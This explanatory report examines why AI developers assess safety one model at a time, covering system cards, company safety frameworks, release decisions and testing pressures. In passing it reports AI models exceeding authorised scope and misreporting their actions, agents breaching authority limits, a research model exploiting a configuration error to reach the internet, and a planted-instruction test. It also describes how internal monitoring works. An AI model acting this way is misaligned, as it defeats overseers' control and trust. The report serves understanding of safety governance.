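# Why AI developers assess safety one model at a time

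## What it means to assess safety one model at a time

Companies that train large AI models test each new one for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, decide whether to release it, and publish a report on what they found. Most of them call this report a system card. Its cover gives the name and version number of one model, or of a few closely related models, and each verdict inside applies to a named model. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol together in November 2026, it rated them separately. EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) that Astra reached the company's High level for AI self-improvement and Sol did not, although both got the top rating, Critical, for cybersecurity.

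In per-model assessment, the subject, the evidence and the verdict all concern one model or one version of it. A single model is a slightly odd unit to assess, because hardly anyone uses a model on its own. People use products that combine a model with other software, and those products have begun to interact with one another.

### Three companies and one model

A made-up example helps to distinguish the terms. A company called Alder trains a model. Birch, a hospital group, builds a purchasing agent on it to order gloves and syringes. Birch's agent negotiates prices with a sales agent that Cedar, a medical supplier, runs on a fourth company's model.

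Alder's *model* is a trained neural network. Its weights, the numbers set in training, identify it, so anyone with a copy of them has the model. Alder is the *developer*. In EU law, the party that puts a model on the market is its provider. Birch is a *deployer*, meaning that it uses AI. Like many deployers, it did not train the model. Birch's staff work with an *AI system*, which is the model together with the software, tools, filters and instructions around it. Birch's system is also an *agent*, because it takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction between steps. The software that lets it plan, use tools and keep notes is its *scaffold*.

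In *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), Singapore AISI, the country's public body for AI safety, compares the model to an engine and the system to the complete product. It points out that the same weakness does different damage in different products. A model on its own may invent a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy, and an agent may go on to pay the wrong refund. A high score on a standard test of models therefore doesn't guarantee that a system built on the model is fit to use.

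The two agents can cause harm when they deal with each other, even though each has a sensible instruction. Birch has told its agent never to run out of stock, so the agent orders more whenever a supplier reports a shortage. Cedar has told its agent to report a shortage and raise the price whenever orders jump. Each agent's response triggers the other's, and Birch can end up with a warehouse full of gloves bought at a ruinous price. This kind of harm, an *interaction failure*, would not show up in tests of each agent alone.

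Two product names can refer to the same model in different systems. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair. Fable has extra safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos relaxes some of them for customers whom Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the next version. For the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic measured misbehaviour in Mythos and inferred that Fable's level would be similar because the underlying model was the same. That inference seems fair when the difference is a filter. It would be much weaker for Birch's agent, which has tools, standing orders and a counterparty that Alder has never seen.

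### From the end of training to the system card

Anthropic writes that its risk assessment "begins with evaluating the capabilities of individual models". It saves snapshots of a model at various points in training. The versions it tests include a "helpful-only" one without safeguards, which refuses far less. Anthropic makes the final judgement on the version it plans to release.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure for these capability tests. Evaluators think of ways the AI could cause harm and design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful ones. They then try to get the model to do the proxy tasks. If the model can do them, the company delays the release or pauses training until it has dealt with the risk.

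For Mythos 5.1, one proxy was a set of virology questions that include images. The model scored 0.58, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. It scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two longer virology tasks, and Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable. Anthropic treats the model as able to give significant help to people with basic training who want to make a known chemical or biological weapon, and applies the corresponding safeguards. It also judged that the model could not replace the rare specialists needed to make a novel weapon.

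Barnett and Thiergart, both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, object that developers tacitly assume a model is safe to deploy if testers cannot get it to do well on proxy tasks. That follows only if the testers thought of every relevant threat and drew out the model's best performance, and if doing the dangerous thing requires being able to do the proxy task. They think developers might one day justify this assumption for misuse by people, but they see no way yet to justify it for an AI acting on its own, which may find routes to harm that no human evaluator considered.

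A model's abilities also differ from what people can do with it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates tests of a model's outputs from what it calls contextual evaluations, such as uplift studies, which compare people doing a task with and without the model. Anthropic uses both kinds. But even an uplift study assesses a single model, and it leaves out any tools, data or second model that Birch might add.

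One of Anthropic's thresholds is poorly suited to assessing a single model. It concerns AI that could automate or greatly speed up research, and one of the company's two reasons for clearing Mythos 5.1 was that it had not seen AI produce a sustained doubling in the pace of its own AI progress. That pace reflects the work of all the company's staff and models, but Anthropic used it to judge one model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disputes the same verdict on the next version, citing an estimate by the outside evaluator METR that AI speeds up AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times. Mowshowitz calls borderline threshold decisions in general "a function of vibes", but grants that most of them turn out well.

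Tests of behaviour come next. They measure what the model tends to do when nobody is pushing it to its limit, such as whether it lies about finishing a task or goes beyond what the user authorised. They therefore use different settings from capability tests. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it measures capabilities at maximum reasoning effort, to find the upper bound, and safety at the lowest setting it deploys, because most use happens there.

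Developers often deliberately run these tests without the rest of the product. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports safety tests that the company ran without system-level safeguards, so the model's own conduct had to meet the safety standard. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as an agent, also without the extra protections it has in production. This is a cautious way to test a model, since filters may fail. But it provides little evidence about Birch, whose instructions and tools are missing, and less about Cedar. The closest test in OpenAI's card to a meeting with Cedar's agent was one in which the model came across a message board where testers had planted instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. The model never followed them, but the board was a stored page, so the test involved no negotiation.

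The third step, testing the safeguards, brings the assessment closer to a whole system, though the system is the developer's own. Outside testers often help. The biosecurity group SecureBio had access to GPT-6.2 Astra from 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of one set of weights under several configurations. An early variant rarely refused requests for help in evading screening when the biological filters were switched off, although every variant with full production safeguards refused. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied an updated variant that refused every time. A test of the finished product alone would have missed this weakness because the filters covered it, which is a good reason to test models separately. However, no one can test at this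 stage the safeguards that Birch will add, or account for any it forgets.

The model then needs approval. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides. The developer then publishes the system card and may add to it later. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September 2026, added two smaller models on 22 September, and a week later added an appendix on a new product, dots. Dots are always-on agents that run on Astra. Each has its own cloud computer, follows up by email and text message, and often hands work to subagents. When OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in October, it again published the safety report as a supplement, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

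In the appendix on dots, OpenAI did assess a system. It compared Astra in the dots scaffold with Astra in its coding product, Codex, and found similarly low rates of severe misbehaviour, which suggests that results for a model carry over between systems to some extent. It also gave dots chains of tasks in which the limits of their authority kept shifting. Testers flagged moderate breaches of those limits in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. The rate more than doubled with the longer chain, although the model's weights were the same. OpenAI looked for this problem and published what it found, but it reported the findings as results for the model.

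Anthropic also publishes risk reports, on their own schedule, that cover all of its models at once along with the company's precautions. Each new system card describes how the new model changes that overall assessment.

### Where the unit came from

The format is older than today's chatbots. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that anyone releasing a trained model should attach a one- or two-page record. It would list the model's maker and version, the uses it was and wasn't meant for, and its test results broken down by groups such as age, sex and skin type. The paper's two worked examples were models that detect smiles in photographs and toxic comments.

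Mitchell and colleagues were concerned that people discovered a model's faults only after it was in use. Commercial face recognition had failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, and she and other researchers later found much higher error rates for darker-skinned women. Mitchell and colleagues borrowed their solution from the electronics industry, where a component comes with a datasheet. The datasheet is useful because the buyer will build the component into something its maker never sees. Accountability was also a concern from the start, and they hoped that people harmed by a model could use its card to pursue remedies.

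Model cards spread widely, especially on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed some 32,000 of them. Large developers meanwhile made the short record much longer. The system card OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023 covered usage rules and monitoring as well as the model, and Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. Later in 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI issued the first safety frameworks, written policies that tie precautions to the dangerous capabilities a company finds in its models.

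### Two explanations and what would tell them apart

According to the *risk explanation*, developers assess single models because most of the danger lies there. If a model can break into well-defended computers, every product built on it inherits that ability, and a thief who copies the weights gets the model without its filters. Fixing the model protects everyone downstream at once. The wording of company policies fits this view. Under OpenAI's framework, "a model meets the Critical threshold" for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and develop working attacks on them without human help.

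According to the *accountability explanation*, developers assess single models because a company controls its own models and can be held answerable for them. Alder can retrain, delay or withdraw its own model, but it cannot inspect Cedar's agent and may know little about what Birch has built. A model also has a name, a date and an owner, which is convenient for managers who approve launches and legislators who need something to regulate. Some laws identify the models they cover by the amount of computation used in training.

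Both explanations can be partly true. A dangerous ability in Alder's weights is both a hazard and something Alder can be blamed for, so either explanation would lead to the same ordinary testing before release. Habit probably plays some part too, since a company that has a 200-page template tends to reuse it.

The meeting between Birch's agent and Cedar's also doesn't help much to tell the two explanations apart. A developer that thinks the danger lies in the weights will not examine such meetings, and neither will one that examines only what it controls. If developers neglect these meetings, that leaves a gap in safety testing but is poor evidence about their reasons.

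Risks that a company fully controls but that do not come from one model acting alone are better evidence of how companies decide what to assess. Suppose Alder uses a thousand copies of its model in its research department, where they divide up tasks, read one another's notes and approve one another's code. Alder owns every copy, can read every log and can stop them all. If companies assess whatever they control, Alder should test the thousand copies together about as carefully as it tests one. If companies instead assess what they judge to be risky, Alder should test the group only to the extent that it believes a thousand copies can do harm that one cannot, and should test more as evidence of such harm builds up.

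If companies neglect groups like this, that would be evidence that control isn't the whole explanation. Accountability could still be part of it, because a company can control something that nobody holds it accountable for. Customers never see Alder's research department, and regulators may not ask about it. A company that tests what outsiders can hold it accountable for would leave the group alone until somebody asked. A company that had investigated and found little extra danger would also leave it alone, but it should be able to explain why.

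OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how hard it can be to infer motives from a single case. The company began monitoring all of the model's tool use inside OpenAI and requiring models to pass alignment tests before internal use. It took these steps after what it calls the Hugging Face incident, and after concluding that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. A company would do this if it was worried about the danger, but also if it expected to be held responsible for the next incident.

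The other informative event would be a change in the unit the law requires companies to assess, say from each model to the whole company or to each large deployment. If the accountability explanation is right, testing hours should move to whatever the new rules named, and the verdict on a single model would become only one input to the assessment. If the risk explanation is right, companies would fill the new document largely with the old tests, and they would keep testing each model before release even if no rule required it. Changes in the testing would therefore be better evidence than changes in the documents, which companies can easily relabel. Legislators might also change the unit because new evidence had persuaded them that the danger lay elsewhere, and the same evidence might have persuaded the companies. The cleanest test would be a legal change that came without such evidence,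 or one that took effect in some countries and not in others.

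## The release decision inside an AI company

AI developers began assessing safety one model at a time before any law required it. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, eleven other companies followed, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU later built on these documents. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of these frameworks and lists capability thresholds first among the elements they share. These are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need new precautions. Google wrote in the first edition of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, that it was dealing with such risks "at the model level", as a complement to its other safety practices.

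This choice is weak evidence for the risk explanation. No law dictated it, but a framework is also a public promise, and any company would rather make promises about things it controls.

### From a worry to a yes-or-no question

Many people worry that AI could help someone start a pandemic, but that worry is too broad for a company to settle before a launch. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) narrows it to a question about one model. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path from the capability to severe harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three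 areas qualify: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

Each area has two thresholds. A model at the High level makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, while a model at the Critical level creates a route with no real precedent. In biology, a model is High if it meaningfully helps people with only basic technical training make a known biological threat. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can carry out the whole process without human help once connected to the right equipment.

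To find out whether a model has crossed the threshold, OpenAI divides the making of a biological weapon into five stages, from the idea to the release, and has experts write tests that cover them. The company sets pass marks for its automated tests in advance. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for deeper work such as laboratory studies. The group doesn't decide on scores alone, because the framework also calls for "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

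If the model has crossed the threshold, the group must decide whether the safeguards are good enough. Staff write a report that matches each route to harm with safeguards and evidence that they work. They might address misuse by showing that users cannot get round the model's refusals, that monitoring would catch misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. They might address misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, by showing that monitors can block the model's actions or that it lacks the permissions to do damage.

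The requirements differ by area. A model with High capability in biology needs security controls, and it needs safeguards against misuse before OpenAI offers it to outsiders. High cybersecurity capability also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. High self-improvement capability requires only security controls. If a model reaches the Critical level in any area, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate. A blog post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the attention to misalignment during internal use but objected that OpenAI never specifies how sure it has to be that the safeguards work. Without that standard, a committee that wants to approve a launch has a lot of discretion.

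Planned releases are the main trigger for this process, but the framework also covers agents for internal use that substantially advance what OpenAI's systems can do, changes such as letting customers fine-tune a model, and updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. Its coverage doesn't depend on the amount of computation used in training, unlike that of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal compliance.

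Google DeepMind asks similar questions but has more levels. Its current rules are in version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated April. Rijo (2026) reported in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that this was still the newest edition in late September. The framework defines five critical capability levels, at which a model could contribute to severe harm, and two lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. A model that reaches an alert threshold, set just below a critical level, may cross that level before its next full test.

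If a model reaches none of these levels, Google deems its risk acceptable, reasoning that it should lack the abilities to contribute much to serious harm. Barnett and Thiergart complained that developers make this assumption tacitly. Google states it openly, which is an improvement, but the assumption's reliability still depends on the list of levels and the tests for them.

### Who signs and who can overrule

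OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only advises. The company's leadership appoints its members and chair, usually for a year at a time, so the people who assess the risk owe their positions to the people who want to launch. The chair has the last word within the group, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the go/no-go decision and accepts whatever risk remains. Leadership can also decide without the group, since the framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". The first body with power over leadership's decision is the board, which can reverse it if necessary. The board's Safety and Security Committee can also demand information and review the decision.

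At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer sign off on a release. Google's framework is less specific. A model that has reached one of its levels needs approval from "the appropriate governance function", which the framework doesn't name. It mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and procedures for escalating disagreements, but an outsider could not tell from it who had approved a particular launch.

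These documents describe committees, reports and signatures. They don't give figures for how many safety staff work on upcoming launches, or how much time those staff have left for other work. They show that launches are one of the main occasions for safety review at these companies, but not that safety teams are organized around launches.

### Why the decision falls at release

A release has a date, so everyone involved knows when the tests have to be finished. It is also visible, so outsiders notice if a powerful model is released without a system card. Some companies also name who approves the release. These features make it easier to hold someone accountable, but they have little to do with how dangerous the model is.

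Other reasons for deciding at release do concern the danger. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot get them back, and anyone can try to strip out the safeguards. OpenAI therefore adjusts its tests if it plans to publish weights, for instance by fine-tuning the model as an attacker would. This reason is weaker for the many leading models that stay on their developers' servers, because the company can still add a filter or withdraw the model. Theft of the weights has much the same effect as publication, but it can happen before release.

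Release also gives people outside the company access to the model. This matters a great deal for dangers such as help with weapons, because the chance of misuse depends on how many people can try. It matters much less for the risk that a model will sabotage its developer's research, or speed that research up beyond anyone's ability to supervise it. A company that timed its checks to when each danger arises would therefore check for misuse before release and for these other problems before internal use.

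The frameworks partly fit this prediction. Google requires safeguards against misuse only for external deployment. For misalignment and automated research, it also requires safeguards for "high-risk" internal deployments, such as using a model to build the company's own security infrastructure. OpenAI makes a similar distinction for cybersecurity. These rules for internal use are better evidence for the risk explanation than the choice of the model as the unit of assessment, because a company interested only in what outsiders can see would have little reason to include internal use. OpenAI's rule for self-improvement fits less well. High self-improvement capability would matter mostly inside the company, yet the rule requires only protection of the weights and systems, not safeguards against a misaligned model used internally.

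### What a check at release misses

The evaluator METR has argued that models can be dangerous before public deployment, and Williams and Freund agree. A thief can copy the weights, and an employee can misuse a version without filters. A model can also do harm through its work for the company. Anthropic's policy describes systems that might interfere with the training of their successors and with the evidence about their safety. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. At that rate, a faulty agent could leave a lot of work in the company's systems before release testing began.

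Google's rules have a gap here. The company must approve high-risk internal use of a model that has reached one of the relevant levels, but the full assessment, which would show whether the model has reached that level, is due only before the first external release. Google says it also assesses risk throughout development, on various versions of a model, "as appropriate". How far this closes the gap depends on what Google considers appropriate.

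Models also change after release. Google treats all versions that come mainly from one foundational training run as the same model, and it repeats the full assessment only if a version has become materially more capable in a way that could undermine the case for accepting its risk. To decide, it compares the new version with the last one it fully assessed. If it compared each version only with the one before, a model could reach a dangerous level of capability through a series of small changes, none large enough to trigger a new assessment.

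This approach works less well for changes outside the weights. Google usually makes the comparison after further training, but a better scaffold can make a model more capable without any training. To account for this, Google tests models with the kind of scaffolding it expects people to build, while OpenAI uses the best scaffolds available and still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model might do later. OpenAI also treats significant new features as a reason to reassess a model, and its appendix on dots is consistent with that rule. But if Birch gives its purchasing agent a new payment tool, nothing changes at Alder, so nothing prompts Alder to run a test.

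Risks that build up across models are even harder to catch, and the frameworks' own criteria can exclude them. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the company can measure it and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Suppose thousands of agents like Birch's and Cedar's slowly destabilized medical supply chains. No capability test of one model would track that harm well, and people could probably still repair the damage at each stage, so it would fail both criteria however bad it eventually became. When OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025, one reason it gave was that many of the risks "require solutions at a systemic or societal level".

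A good argument for these criteria is that a threshold nobody can measure cannot stop a launch. OpenAI keeps a second list of capabilities that need more research, including a model's ability to collude with the models that oversee it. But a company that tracks only what it can measure in a model will list only dangers that come from models, so its list is poor evidence that models are the source of most danger.

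Risk can also build up when developers compare their models with competitors'. When Google decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, it may consider what is already public. If other models are similarly capable and have weak safeguards, releasing one more adds little risk. Suppose ten developers have models that could help a novice make a known poison, and nine have released theirs with poor safeguards. The tenth, Alder, can correctly argue that its release hardly matters, but the ninth could have said nearly the same, and so could the eighth. Each judgement might be right, yet the total risk could grow well beyond what any of the ten would have accepted. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards for similar reasons, but on stricter terms. It must rigorously confirm that a competitor has released such a system without comparable safeguards, publicly admit that it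 is adjusting its own, and keep them more protective than the competitor's.

Google's threshold for AI research fits a single model as badly as Anthropic's does. It applies to a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, but in the same table Google writes that it expects the acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". Google concludes that stealing one model's weights would therefore help a thief less, which makes very costly protection harder to justify, but it still attaches the threshold to a model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers one model, likewise finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. If that finding changed, it is not obvious which model Google should hold back.

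### Anthropic's periodic reports

Anthropic has partly moved away from this system. As late as 10 February 2026, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by a single model, Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic 2026, policy history). Two weeks later it rewrote the policy and introduced company-wide Risk Reports.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, requires a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each release. Each report describes the company's "models and actions" as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It must cover every publicly deployed model, as well as internal models that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those in an earlier report. These internal models include, at a minimum, any that Anthropic is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic must also estimate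 the overall risk, explain whether the benefits justify it, and review decisions about internal use made since the last report.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its own models add little to the risk from everyone else's, the board and the trust must approve the report too. This is a useful check on an argument that every developer could make, because the people running the launch can't accept it on their own.

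With periodic reports alone, a model that Anthropic began using internally the day after one report's cut-off date might not appear in a published report for almost seven months. The policy therefore requires separate analyses of individual models in the most serious cases. Anthropic must publish one when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. Because the 30 days run from the determination rather than the first day of use, the public may learn of such a model well after Anthropic starts using it.

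Much of the evidence still concerns single models. The Risk Report must list test results, other evidence and the safeguards in place for each model in scope. Anthropic can analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping, and in its recommendations for the whole industry it suggests that one analysis might cover a broad category of models instead of being redone at each release. So the final verdict on the company now rests on tests that mostly concern individual models. This could be because Anthropic thinks that dangerous abilities are in a model's weights but that the total risk depends on how the company uses its models. It could also be because Anthropic changed the cover document and kept the tests it already had.

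Outside pressure may also have influenced the change. Williams and Freund note that the contents of a Risk Report broadly match what companies are expected to provide under a Californian law and an EU code of practice. Anthropic's own main reason for the rewrite was that one company cannot contain the risk alone.

Another reason, which Williams and Freund discuss, is that the yes-or-no question gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Under the old policy, crossing one could force the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or even to pause. A Risk Report lets Anthropic say that risk is high and proceed anyway. That should make its statements more honest, but it also makes them less likely to halt development or deployment. Anthropic dropped language implying that it would pause if it could not keep risk acceptable, which Williams and Freund think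 makes it more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Overall, they moderately favour the new policy, partly because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They also point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own progress.

### Two decisions in 2026

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official as saying that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

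This decision concerned one model and followed the framework fairly closely. The framework calls for OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI stopped only the work that didn't meet its new controls, but it also hadn't definitely concluded that Astra was Critical. Fortune (2026) reported that it had, which goes further than OpenAI's own wording.

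Eleven days later the company described a much broader slowdown. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company cited the Hugging Face incident among its reasons but told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to it. Fortune described the slowdown as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety.

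This second step applied to the training process and the computers it ran on, neither of which has a launch date. OpenAI required stronger isolation for any work that executes code written by a model, whichever model wrote it. It also extended its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computation as the work being monitored. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

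OpenAI still used each model's capability to decide how carefully to watch the whole process, which seems a reasonable way to combine the two units. The monitoring applies to training and testing with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra has to meet a stricter standard. The company also said that it needed to go beyond its current framework, which suggests that the existing rules had not led it to protect its research environment well enough in advance.

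The second decision concerned a single version, GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The News International, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the launch had been due in October in both ChatGPT and Codex (*OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within the scope its user had authorised, and the other tested whether it reported its actions properly (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

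The per-model system worked as intended when OpenAI tested a finished model, disliked the result and gave up a planned launch. The faults Jain described were in the model's behaviour, so OpenAI was prepared to stop a release for reasons other than a capability threshold. The decision was narrow, since OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra the following month and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

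Comparing a model with its predecessor will reveal whether it has got worse, but if the predecessor already exceeded its authority too often, the new model can do so just as often and still look fine. Shelving a release leaves the weights on the company's own computers. Whether OpenAI's researchers may go on using such a model is a separate decision, without a launch to force it or a system card to explain it.

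## Product launches, testing time and competition

*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI shelved, had become more persistent in completing tasks. OpenAI needed to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Customers generally want persistence from an agent, so the trait that worried the safety team was probably also a selling point. Developers both sell and test models by name, which gives them commercial reasons to assess safety one model at a time.

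### From the price list to the test plan

A business that builds on AI usually pays for access to a particular model. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026 and charges $3 for it per million input tokens (words or pieces of words) and $15 per million output tokens. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Neon third on its index of model ability in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Neon scored 61, one point more than Google's own Gemini 4 Carbon, and cost about 17% less per task than Carbon at Carbon's standard price. A company like Birch can use these figures to decide whether to switch. Users of a consumer app may not make that choice themselves. Constantin reported in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (2026) that Neon replaced another model, Argon, in the Gemini app.

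Once a company has chosen a launch date, its testers have to finish by then. They can't do the final tests until the model is nearly complete, so they have little time before the launch. Delaying the launch puts the company at a disadvantage because competitors keep releasing models. For example, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol the day before Google launched Neon.

The system card then has to serve people judging the product as well as people judging its safety. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), which covers two voice models, first describes how natural their conversations would feel and which model paying users would get by default, and then turns to safety. Both groups can use a comparison between a named model and its predecessor. They would find it harder to use a result about a mixture of several companies' agents, because it might not show which model to buy or which to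 withhold from release.

### How long testers get

Neon was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, and it launched with 12 days left on Google's discount for Carbon. This pace is only weak evidence of limited testing, because Artificial Analysis found Neon slightly more capable than Carbon, and Google's framework doesn't require a full new assessment for every small improvement.

Reports from OpenAI's own testers are better evidence. JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) recounts an April 2025 Financial Times story based on accounts from eight people who were OpenAI staff or outside testers. They said they had "just days" for evaluations that normally took several months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023.

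The complaints also concerned the quality of the tests. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI had committed to specialised tests for misuse, such as help with biological weapons. These can require custom datasets, outside experts and fine-tuning, which is further training to see what an attacker could get the model to do. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. A former employee also criticised the company for testing checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of a model still in development.

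OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The point about automation is reasonable, since a computer can run in a night what once took people weeks. But faster tests of the ordinary model don't answer the complaint about fine-tuning, because they won't reveal what someone could make the model do after further training.

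Testing early checkpoints gives testers more time, but the model they test is slightly different from the final version. OpenAI has described giving outside testers early checkpoints, which seems sensible if the company repeats the important tests on the final version. For GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio had 18 days from getting access to delivering its final report, which is longer than "just days" but far shorter than several months.

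OpenAI has also accepted some delays since 2025. In September 2026, its chief executive said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI wrote that securing its research environment that summer had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. These delays show that OpenAI will sometimes put safety ahead of its schedule, but not that testers now get longer with a finished model, since the September pause stopped evaluations too.

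### Missing and late system cards

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. Its explanation to TechCrunch was that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model" (quoted in AllSides, 2025). OpenAI argued that its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*, an article from May 2025, reports that the company also argued that GPT-4.1 didn't introduce new ways of interacting with a model.

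This argument is reasonable for dangerous capabilities, because a model weaker than one the company has already assessed is unlikely to add much risk. It is less convincing for behaviour, since a less capable model can still lie about its work or exceed its authority. OpenAI also first released GPT-4.1 only to developers, who would build it into products that OpenAI hadn't seen.

OpenAI has since documented some fairly modest updates. It published the *GPT‑5.1 Instant and GPT‑5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* in November 2025, although the safeguards were largely the same as for GPT-5. It followed the same practice in October 2026 with a supplement for GPT-6.1 Terra.

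Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is a clearer case of a late report, because Google said when it launched the model in late March 2025 that it "leads common benchmarks by meaningful margins". Google did not publish a model card with the launch. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, pointed out that Google had promised the White House in 2023 to publish safety reports for major new models that advanced the state of the art. Google told them on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming".

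Google's six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared on 16 April. An AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome", according to Kahn and Nolan (2025) in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. In the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google said it would publish one detailed technical report per model family, after the 2.5 series became generally available, and would report on dangerous capabilities separately at regular intervals. A longer report followed in late June.

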